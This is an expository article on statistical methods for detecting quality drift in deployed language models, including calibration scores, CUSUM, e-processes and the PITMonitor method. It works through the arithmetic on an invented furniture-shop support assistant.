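# Monitoring statistics for deployed language models: calibration scores, conformity scores, human corrections and subgroup error rates

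## What a monitoring statistic is and why the usual loss is missing

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Companies build these models into chatbots, search services and coding tools, and test them before release. After release, the requests come from people the company didn't choose, the surrounding software changes, and the answers can get worse. A monitoring statistic is a number that an operator computes from stored records of the model's use and tracks over time to detect any decline in the answers. The idea is old in manufacturing, where inspectors chart measurements of finished parts and stop the production line when the measurements shift.

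The usual software monitoring tools track response time, availability and error codes. A model can do well on all of these while its answers deteriorate, which Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call silent failure. For example, an assistant that starts quoting last year's refund rules can still reply in two seconds. Research on monitoring these failures is still young. Of the 94 academic and trade sources they reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, but 45 of those 78 report no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production.

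*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists statistics that an operator might monitor. A calibration score measures how closely the model's confidence (its stated or computed probability of being right) matches the share of its answers that are right. A conformity score measures how well a new case fits a reference set of earlier cases; analysts often convert it into a rank between 0 and 1, called the conformal p-value. A human correction signal is any log record of a person rejecting, repairing, repeating or stopping the model's work. A subgroup error rate is the share of wrong or failed answers within one part of the traffic, such as conversations in Spanish. Xie also lists a retrieval-consistency score. The paper is a short invited discussion for *The American Statistician* and contains no experiments, so it gives reasons to try these statistics but no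 evidence that they work.

### From one record to a stream of scores

In Xie's notation a completed interaction is a record

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the prompt with its context, $R_t$ is the response, and $U_t$ is the feedback that arrives afterwards from the user, a tool or the environment. The index $t$ counts interactions in order, and the stored series of records is the interaction log. A function then turns each record into one number, the monitored score:

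$$Z_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{F}_{t-1}).$$

The symbol $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for everything recorded in the log before interaction $t$. Xie writes the number as $S_t$ when constructing it and as $Z_t$ when using it as input to an alarm, but one symbol is enough for both.

A score can be as crude as 1 if the customer writes again about the same matter within seven days and 0 otherwise. Other scores need the history, such as one that compares a customer's question with the questions the same customer asked last month. The history also matters because a response can affect the next prompt. A person who gets a useless answer rephrases the question, so any method that treats the log entries as independent makes a false assumption.

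Reducing the record to $\phi_t$ discards almost all of its information, and no alarm rule applied afterwards can recover it. For example, if a customer believes a wrong answer and doesn't come back, the repeat-contact score is 0, the same as for a good answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an online furniture shop runs a customer-support assistant which handles 10,000 conversations a week. One conversation counts as one interaction. The assistant can look up help articles, call tools that read orders or issue refunds, and pass the customer to an employee. Employees grade a random 200 conversations a week as right or wrong, and the grades arrive a week later. The log has these fields:

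| Part of the record | Fields in the shop's log |
|---|---|
| Prompt and context, $P_t$ | Time; conversation number; customer's messages; language; product area; new or returning customer; version of the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the model); help articles retrieved; version of the article index |
| Response, $R_t$ | Reply text; model name and version; decoding settings; the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1; tool calls and their results; outcome type |
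| Feedback, $U_t$ | Customer's next message; thumbs up or down; request for an employee; employee's edits to the reply; repeat contact within seven days; grade, for the sampled 200 |

The outcome type is answer, abstain, escalate or authorize an action, which are the examples given in *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems. Without the version fields, nobody can later connect a change in a score with a change in the system. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who label text with language models, recommends recording the provider, model name, version or date, numerical precision and batch size. It also recommends keeping a fixed audit set of items with known properties and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change.

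Real logs are seldom this complete. The shop would probably keep the chat text, the order tool and the employees' tickets in three separate systems. Practitioners raised logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the barriers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards institute NIST based on three workshops and a literature review.

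### Why nobody can simply follow the loss

The natural statistic to monitor would be the supervised loss, a measure of error that requires a correct answer or a grade for each case. Methods for monitoring it are well developed where these labels exist. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) compute an upper confidence bound on a model's average loss before deployment and a lower confidence bound on its average loss since. They raise an alarm when the second bound exceeds the first by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points of accuracy.

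The loss separates harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. The distortion that looked mildest, a shift in the digit's position, did the most damage, while other visible distortions did little. Someone who watched only the inputs would have ranked them wrongly. Every substitute for the loss is less able to make this distinction, which is a reason for caution about all four statistics.

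Their procedure accepts labels that arrive late or cover only some of the cases, but it still needs some labels, and these are scarce for the support assistant. A question such as how to return an assembled chair has many acceptable answers, so the shop cannot check the reply against a stored one, and somebody has to read and judge it. At five minutes each, grading all 10,000 conversations would take 833 hours a week, or about 21 full-time employees. The shop learns of some errors only weeks later, when the refund fails to arrive, and never learns of others because the customer gives up. Rao and colleagues found complaints in both the literature and the workshops that labels after deployment are often late, expensive or missing. Asking customers is a poor substitute. One workshop participant expected people to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to answer.

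A model's output can also affect the labels needed to check it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes this problem in hospitals, where a system's recommendation may change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Similarly, if the shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that no refund is possible, the customer may never file a claim, and the log will then have no claim decision to compare with the advice. The review also describes a partial remedy from clinical imaging, in which a language model extracts substitute labels from radiologists' written reports. These labels contain errors, as do the grades from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

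That leaves the 200 human grades a week. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the standard error of a weekly estimate is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about four points either way. A fall from 90% to 88% would be hard to distinguish from this noise for many weeks. The grades are still worth collecting because they are the only direct measurement of correctness in the log, but they reveal changes slowly. The main reason to use the other scores is the hope that they reveal changes sooner.

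### What can change

Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of a monitored score, whatever caused it. In the furniture shop, a sale may change the users by bringing in first-time buyers, or a supplier's recall of a bed frame may change the prompts. The shop may edit the system prompt, load new help articles into the index, or tighten its policy on what the assistant must refuse to discuss. A tool may break, so that the order lookup returns an empty page and the model answers without the order details. The company that supplies the model may also replace it with a new version. Older research on drift mostly concerned the inputs and their relation to the labels. Xie argues that for language models, the list of causes must also cover the whole system around the model, including the loop by which users' feedback shapes later behaviour.

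A single score does not separate these causes. More repeat contacts in November may mean a worse model or just more Christmas orders. One way to take the customers out of the comparison is to run two versions of the system on the same stored requests. *RADE* defines a simple statistic for this, the probability that the outcome type differs between consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

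where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome type that version $t$ chooses for request $x$. If 30 of 500 stored requests change type after an update, the estimate is 0.06, and an employee can read those 30. The framework is candid about the blind spot. When both versions answer and the second answer is wrong, the outcome type stays the same and the statistic does not move. It also requires the operator to know that an update took place.

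Version changes also cause a problem, because a monitor compares new scores with those from a reference period of normal operation. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, points out that a provider's release is outside the customer's change control yet invalidates the old baseline. It proposes suspending the agent until a validation run has built a new one. That is probably too strict for a support desk, and if the new version is worse, a new reference period makes the worse level the norm. The shop should therefore compare the two versions once, on the same audit set, before it discards the old reference scores.

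Sometimes no clean reference period exists. In experiments on long dialogues, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the decline began at the first turn, so the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour already contained it. With detectors tuned to a 5% false alarm rate, one main score could not meet that target in most configurations, and the others caught at most 11% of the drifts within 33 turns. These streams are very short. A shop with 10,000 conversations a week has far more data, but it would also lack a clean reference period if it began logging after the decline had begun.

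### Alarms, false alarms and delay

An alarm rule computes a detection statistic $W_t$ from the scores so far and stops when it passes a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}.$$

The alarm time $\tau$ is a stopping time, meaning the decision to stop at interaction $t$ depends only on the log up to that point. If the change happened at time $\kappa$, the detection delay is the number of interactions between $\kappa$ and the alarm. The false alarm rate is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A lower threshold shortens the delay but raises the false alarm rate.

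That probability is meaningful only for a stated period. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the chance of a false alarm ever occurring, however long the monitor runs. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses the same term for the reciprocal of the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing changes. An average run length of 520,000 conversations gives the shop roughly one false alarm a year, indefinitely. With a lifetime bound of 5%, at least 19 out of 20 such shops would never have a false alarm.

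The most common mistake is to forget that monitoring repeats the test. Suppose that the shop compares each day's scores with the reference period and investigates whenever the p-value is below 0.05. On a day without any change the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one within a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{365} \approx 0.999999993,$$

and the shop should expect about 18 of them. The chance passes one half after two weeks. Testing weekly only brings the yearly figure down to 93%.

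Tests on overlapping windows are correlated, so their combined false-alarm rate differs from that of independent tests, but it is still too high. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a rolling test at the 0.05 level on streams of language-model scores in which nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of them. Dividing the error budget among the tests controls false alarms but makes the monitor slow to react, because the threshold for 365 daily tests falls to 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. Podkopaev and Ramdas compared such corrections with a bound designed for continuous use and found that bound tighter at every sample size they considered.

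### CUSUM

The classical answer is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up evidence for a change and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(Z_t)}{p_0(Z_t)}\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_t \geq h.$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of the score in the reference period and $p_1$ is its distribution after the change. For the repeat-contact score, if the rate rises from 10% in the reference period to 15% after the change, each repeat contact adds $\log(0.15/0.10) = 0.405$ to the sum and each conversation without one subtracts 0.057. The sum tends downwards and keeps returning to zero before the change, then climbs by an average of 0.0122 per conversation afterwards.

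This average climb, $D$, determines how quickly a change can be detected. Under a classical lower bound, which *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) restates for language models, the expected delay is at least about $\ln\gamma / D$ for any rule with an average run length of $\gamma$. CUSUM approaches this bound as $\gamma$ grows. With one false alarm a year, $\gamma$ is 520,000 and the bound is about 1,100 conversations, less than a day's traffic. If the rate rises only from 10% to 11%, a change one fifth as large, $D$ shrinks to 0.00054 and the bound grows more than twentyfold, to about 24,000 conversations, or nearly two and a half weeks of traffic.

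These figures are optimistic, since they assume independent conversations and a known $p_1$. Itkin's own experiment tried to detect the token (a word or piece of a word) at which a model starts to make things up within a single answer. The bound was 1.3 tokens, but the best detector needed 11 to 13 in the cases it caught, and every detector caught fewer than a third of cases at that strict false alarm rate. Itkin traces most of the gap to the score, which carried less than a quarter of the information in the underlying features. An operator should probably improve $\phi_t$ before improving the alarm rule.

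### E-processes

CUSUM needs the distributions of scores before and after the change, or a good guess at them, and the shop rarely knows what a worse assistant will look like. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against "no change" that an operator can check at any time without raising the false alarm rate. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit and, before each new score arrives, bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no bet makes money on average, so steady winnings are evidence that it is false. When many distributions count as "no change", the gambler plays against each of them at once, and the e-process is the smallest of the resulting fortunes.

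Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits the gambler's luck. If nothing has changed, then

$$P(\exists\, t \geq 1 : E_t \geq 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha,$$

where $E_t$ is the e-process after $t$ scores. An operator who wants a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 5% sets the alarm at 20, and for 1% at 100. Nobody has to fix the number of looks in advance, because the bound covers the whole path.

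For scores between 0 and 1 the bet can be very simple. In the form that Li uses, each new score multiplies the wealth by

$$e_t = 1 + \lambda_t\,(m - Z_t),$$

where $m$ is the average score in the reference period and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. With $m = 0.80$ and $\lambda_t = 0.5$, a score of 0.60 multiplies the wealth by 1.10 and a score of 0.90 by 0.95. If quality dropped and every score were exactly 0.70, the wealth would grow by 5% per conversation and pass 20 after 62 conversations. Real scores vary, and variation slows the growth.

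The guarantee requires the expected score, given the past, to stay at or above $m$ as long as nothing has changed, but the conversations need not be independent. Harder questions every Saturday would break this condition, and so would a value of $m$ estimated from too few cases. Li leaves a slack of 0.05 below the estimated baseline when watching for a fall in quality. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly describes how learning a method's bets from past data weakens its guarantee from an exact one to one that holds with high probability over the sample used for learning.

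A long quiet period can also delay the alarm, because the gambler may lose money for months while nothing changes and then has to win it back. To address this, Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every step and add up the results. Their method gives up the lifetime guarantee and controls the average run length instead, which is probably better for a service that will run for years.

All these delays count from the moment a score exists. In the shop, CUSUM might find a jump in repeat contacts within a day's worth of conversations, but the shop has to wait seven days to learn whether each customer came back, so the alarm comes more than a week after the change. The four statistics differ a good deal in this respect:

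| Statistic | Log fields needed | Labels needed | Delay before the score exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | Stated confidence; reply; grade | A right-or-wrong grade for each scored case; a random sample will do | About a week in the shop, until the grades arrive; the confidence alone is available at once |
| Conformity score | Prompt, reply or features of them; stored scores from the reference period | None if the score uses only prompt and reply; correct answers if it measures error | Seconds, if it needs no labels |
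| Human correction signal | Customer's next message; rating; request for an employee; employee's edits; repeat contact | No grades, but a tested rule for recognising a correction | From the next message to seven days |
| Subgroup error rate | Language, product area or customer type; grade or other mark of failure | Group membership and a grade for each scored case | About a week for the grades, then longer to collect enough of them: a group with 3% of the traffic gets about six of the 200 weekly grades |

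## Theory and simulation: calibration scores

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if a share $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. A support assistant that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong 30%.

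### Where the confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. The product of these probabilities shrinks as the reply gets longer, so analysts usually take their geometric mean,

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_L\right)^{1/L},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the first token given the question, each later $p$ is the probability of its token given the question and the tokens before it, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the reply. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6. This costs one extra number per reply, provided that the supplier releases the probabilities. Some suppliers don't, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out. It also reports that token probabilities can match correctness well on multiple-choice questions but deviate from it substantially in free text. One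 likely reason is that a right answer can take many wordings, which have to share the probability between them.

The shop can instead have the model state its confidence as a number. This works with any supplier and takes a few extra tokens, or a second short request if the shop asks for the number after the model has answered. The number changes with the wording of the prompt, so the shop has to keep the wording constant and log its version.

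Agreement among repeated samples takes the most computation to measure. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) draws 10 replies to the same question and uses the share that match the answer under evaluation, so seven matches give 0.7. In the furniture shop, that would mean 100,000 extra replies a week for all conversations, or 2,000 for the 200 that employees grade. The number of samples varies considerably between studies. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws four per question by default and 32 for problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. *CGES* (2025) describes methods that use fewer samples by stopping once the latest replies agree. Support replies add two requirements that contest problems don't have. The shop needs a way to decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing, and it needs a simulated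 refund tool for the repeated runs, because with the real one the customer may be refunded ten times.

Researchers disagree about which source is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies with conflicting rankings and shows that the ranking can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers. For monitoring, keeping to one source matters more than choosing the best one. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so switching between them would look like drift. The shop also has to establish its own baseline, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on recent releases from nine model families.

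### The signed gap, ECE and the Brier score

Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i).$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. The gap is easy to explain to a manager, but opposite errors cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and another 100 with 0.7, and 80 in each group are right. The gap is zero, although the model is overconfident by ten points in the first group and underconfident by ten in the second. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, considers this pattern the worst failure for safety, because the confidence is least reliable where it is highest.

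Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancellation. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar z_k - \bar c_k\right|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $\bar c_k$ their mean confidence and $\bar z_k$ their accuracy. In the example it is 0.10.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

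$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar c_k - \bar z_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar z_k - \bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the overall accuracy, and the split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a small value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and so how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.

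The following cases are invented. They show how the scores move together or apart:

| Case | Confidence and accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with two levels of confidence | Half at 0.9 with 90% right, half at 0.7 with 70% right | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Errors cancel | Half at 0.9 with 80% right, half at 0.7 with 80% right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |
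| Calibrated, with one level of confidence | All at 0.8, 80% right | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both fall | All at 0.6, 60% right | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Only accuracy falls | All at 0.8, 60% right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Only confidence rises | All at 0.9, 80% right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |

Each of these scores contains the correctness label $z_i$, so calculating a calibration score requires the same 200 grades a week as estimating accuracy.

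Some audits avoid the need for labels by testing whether a model's confidences in logically related statements are consistent. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) states that no audit of this kind can detect a change in the correct answers alone. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the help articles. Customers ask the same questions and get the same replies with the same confidence, but the replies are now wrong.

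### Small windows exaggerate ECE

ECE averages absolute values, so random noise doesn't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model has an accuracy of about 0.8 and 200 of its graded answers are sorted into ten equally filled bins, each bin holds 20 answers and the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20}$, or 0.089. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the expected ECE is about 0.07, although the true calibration error is zero. With 2,000 answers, the expected ECE is about 0.02. Spreading the confidences evenly between 0.6 and 1 hardly changes either figure.

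This could easily mislead the shop. If it pools ten weeks of grades for the reference period and then computes ECE weekly, the score jumps from 0.02 to 0.07 in the first week and stays there. A fall in traffic also raises the score. If the shop grades a fixed 2% of conversations and traffic drops by three quarters in January, the 50 remaining grades give an ECE of about 0.13.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They generated outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences that imitated a real image classifier, and computed ECE on samples of 200 with 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large although the true error was zero. They found the bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models, so in monitoring it would do the most damage during a healthy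 reference period. The bias also affected the choice between methods of correcting a model's confidence. Across ten image classifiers, ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in only three cases, compared with seven for a version that adapts the number of bins to the data.

The bias also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of ECE and shows that, above 50% accuracy, it shrinks as accuracy rises. So if a calibrated model's accuracy and confidence both fall from 0.8 to 0.6, the expected ECE on 200 answers rises from 0.07 to about 0.09, even though the model is still calibrated. Binning also produces an error in the opposite direction, because over- and underconfident answers can cancel within a bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration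 Error* (2024) notes that binned ECE therefore converges to a value at or below the true error as the sample grows. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but allows more cancellation.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They use one part of the graded answers to fit a function that corrects the confidences, then measure how much it reduces a loss on the rest. This reduction is their estimate, and on average it is never too high, but it can be too low if the correction is poor. They prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in a very simple setting. Their method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

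The signed gap is probably the better score to chart for a shop with 200 grades a week. The gap's expected value is zero for a calibrated model at any sample size, and its standard error on 200 answers is at most 0.028 when accuracy is 0.8. If the shop also wants ECE, it should compare windows with the same number of grades and the same bins.

### When calibration and the loss disagree

Suppose the order lookup starts returning empty pages, and accuracy and confidence both fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Wrong answers double from 2,000 to 4,000 a week, but the calibration gap stays at zero because confidence has fallen as much as accuracy. An operator who charts only calibration would miss this serious failure.

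The Brier score does rise, from 0.16 to 0.24, and its decomposition attributes the whole rise to uncertainty and none to reliability. Mean confidence is easier to monitor, because the shop can compute it on all 10,000 conversations without grading any of them. A fall of 20 points would show on the first day. Mean confidence is therefore worth charting separately, even though it can't reveal an error that the model makes with unchanged confidence.

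In the converse case, a model update raises confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 while accuracy stays at 0.8. The shop can't detect this change from the supervised loss if it measures that loss as the share of wrong answers. But the gap between confidence and accuracy rises to 0.10, which is more than three standard errors with one week of grades. The change matters if the shop uses confidence to decide which answers to check. For example, if an employee checks every answer with confidence below 0.85, many wrong answers that would have been checked before the update no longer are.

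ECE can also change just because accuracy has changed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this for a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. With accuracy $a$, its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, so an overconfident model improves on both scores just by making fewer mistakes. In their experiments, differences in accuracy between pairs of models had a correlation of −0.67 with differences in ECE. They propose comparing models only after equalising accuracy. One of their methods gives each right answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2 to bring a model with 80% accuracy down to 60%.

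The weighting helps to diagnose an alarm, but building it into the alarm would be a mistake. In the return-policy example, confidence stays at 0.8 while accuracy falls to 0.6, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. If the shop reweights the reference period to 60% accuracy, that period also has an ECE of 0.20, and the difference disappears. This correctly indicates that the model expresses confidence as it did before, but it also hides the fact that the confidence has become wrong, which the monitor should report.

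### PITMonitor

The shop could set up a calibration alarm by feeding each difference $c_i - z_i$ into CUSUM. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a more general method called PITMonitor, which checks for any change in the relation between forecasts and outcomes. The method has five steps.

The theory of calibration scores begins with the probability integral transform, or PIT. A model forecasts a number by giving a distribution with cumulative distribution function $\hat F$, and the PIT is that function evaluated at the actual outcome, $U = \hat F(Y)$. If the forecast gave a 90% chance that a sofa would arrive within 12 days and it arrives at the end of day 12, $U$ is 0.9. For a calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are too narrow, too many values fall near 0 or 1.

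Right-or-wrong grades need a randomised calibration score, which Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) define in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*. For an answer with confidence 0.8, a wrong grade becomes a random number between 0 and 0.2, and a right grade becomes one between 0.2 and 1. If 80% of such answers are right, these numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If only 60% are right, numbers below 0.2 come up twice as often as they should.

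Next, PITMonitor ranks each new value among all the values so far, $R_t = \#\{s \le t : U_s \le U_t\}$. If nothing has changed, every rank from 1 to $t$ is equally likely, whatever the distribution of $U$. The third step rescales the rank into a p-value,

$$p_t = \frac{R_t - 1 + V_t}{t},$$

where $V_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the steps between ranks. If the 391st value has rank 371, its p-value lies between 0.946 and 0.949. As long as nothing changes, the p-values are uniform.

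The fourth step is a bet that they aren't. PITMonitor keeps a histogram of past p-values with $B$ bins, each starting with a count of one. When a new p-value falls into bin $b$, the bet pays

$$e_t = B\,\frac{c_b}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $c_b$ is the count in that bin before the update. With ten bins and 390 earlier p-values, the counts add up to 400. A p-value in a bin with a count of 60 multiplies the stake by 1.5, and one in a bin with a count of 30 multiplies it by 0.75. Uniform p-values make no money on average. After a change they crowd into certain bins, the histogram fills up there, and the bets start to pay.

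Finally, the method has to allow for not knowing when the change will come. It divides the initial stake among bets that start at every possible time $t$, with shares $w_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ that add up to one. The total, called a mixture e-process, needs only one line per update:

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad M_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm when } M_t \ge 1/\alpha.$$

By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. However, bets that start late get tiny shares of the total stake. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a bet that starts at observation 2,500 has to multiply its share by about 125 million to trigger the alarm on its own, while a single bet that holds the whole stake has to multiply it by 20.

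Farran tested the method on a synthetic regression problem that is a standard benchmark for drift detectors. A small neural network learned to predict a number together with its uncertainty, and 10,000 test streams each contained 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm on 3.8% of the streams, within its limit of 5%, and detected the drift on the other 96.2%. The comparison included ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages within a window of adjustable length:

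| Type of drift | Mean delay, PITMonitor | Mean delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Abrupt in part of the input range, then expanding | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN was faster than PITMonitor in every case and raised false alarms on only 0.9% of streams. That rate applies to 2,500 observations, and ADWIN has no guarantee for an unlimited run. Even so, these results give no reason to expect an earlier alarm from PITMonitor. PITMonitor's advantages are that its guarantee lasts for the whole run and that it can detect a change in confidence that leaves accuracy unchanged. Results for the other six detectors show why such a guarantee is useful. At their default settings, four of them raised false alarms on more than 90% of streams.

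PITMonitor needs outcomes, so the shop has to count these delays in graded answers. At 200 grades a week, 77 observations take less than three days and 189 take about a week, but 1,919 take nearly ten weeks. Waiting for the grades adds another week.

A long quiet period weakens the method further, because new p-values have to outweigh a histogram full of old, uniform ones. Suppose that after a change the p-values fall in only half of the 100 bins. If the quiet period lasted 2,500 observations (about three months of the shop's grades), Farran's formula, with an even histogram at the start, gives an average gain per bet of 3.7% after 100 more observations. If it lasted 10,000 observations (about a year), the gain is only 1%. Meanwhile the signal fades, because the changed values join the pool against which PITMonitor ranks new ones. Farran suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting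 the histogram.

The method also raises an alarm when calibration improves, so somebody has to inspect the histogram of $U$ to see which way it moved. A change in what customers ask about can also trigger an alarm. If the model is overconfident only about assembly questions and a new product line brings more of them, the distribution of $U$ shifts although the model hasn't changed. The method also misses a failure in which accuracy and confidence fall together from 0.8 to 0.6, because $U$ is uniform before and after.

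### Testing calibration or testing for change

PITMonitor doesn't raise an alarm for a model whose overconfidence has been constant from the start. Arnold and colleagues test calibration itself by betting that the PIT values aren't uniform, using a curve fitted to the earlier values. Their test would eventually raise an alarm for a model with steady 0.9 confidence and 80% accuracy.

Their data on weather forecasts for 22 German stations from 2009 to early 2014 show why the continuous check matters. For wind speed at Schwerin, the histogram for the whole period looked nearly uniform, but the evidence against calibration had passed ten million to one by the end of 2011, then collapsed as the bias changed direction. A single test at the end would have missed two long stretches of bad forecasts. The collapse also shows that an e-process can fall while forecasts are still miscalibrated, because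 the errors have changed into a kind against which the gambler isn't yet betting.

*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) develops a simpler bet for right-or-wrong grades. If the model's confidence is $p$ and the gambler believes the true probability is $q$, a right answer multiplies the wealth by $q/p$ and a wrong one by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, the factors are 0.75 and 2. If the true probability is 0.6, the wealth passes 20 after about 29 graded answers, roughly one day's share of the shop's grades. If accuracy has slipped only to 0.75 and the gambler bets with $q = 0.75$, it takes about 400 answers, or two weeks of grades.

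In practice nobody knows $q$, so Henzi and colleagues estimate it from earlier answers, assuming only that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. With this estimate, their test detected fewer miscalibrated models in simulations than the classical Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts cases into bins. But the classical test's result can depend heavily on the choice of bins, which is a worse problem. On predictions of credit-card defaults in Taiwan, its p-value for a single prediction method ranged from 0 to 0.91.

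If a language model states a confidence of exactly 1 and the answer is wrong, the bet pays an infinite amount and the test rejects calibration on that one case. The shop would have to cap the stated confidence, perhaps at 0.99.

No real model is perfectly calibrated, and Valentin points out that with enough data any test of exact calibration will reject every model, however small the error. He recommends a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, and a one-sided test that detects only overconfidence. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.05 means betting against 0.75 instead of 0.8, which lengthens the wait from 29 answers to about 55. Valentin's own online monitor, which tracked a simulated robot's estimates of its position, was not very sensitive. With the drift at twice its baseline strength, it raised an alarm within 500 steps in nine of 20 runs.

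Even a good test can miss errors that average out over all the traffic. *Bet on Features* (2026) treats overall calibration as the weakest requirement and lets the bets depend on recorded features of each case, though it does this for quantile forecasts rather than graded answers.

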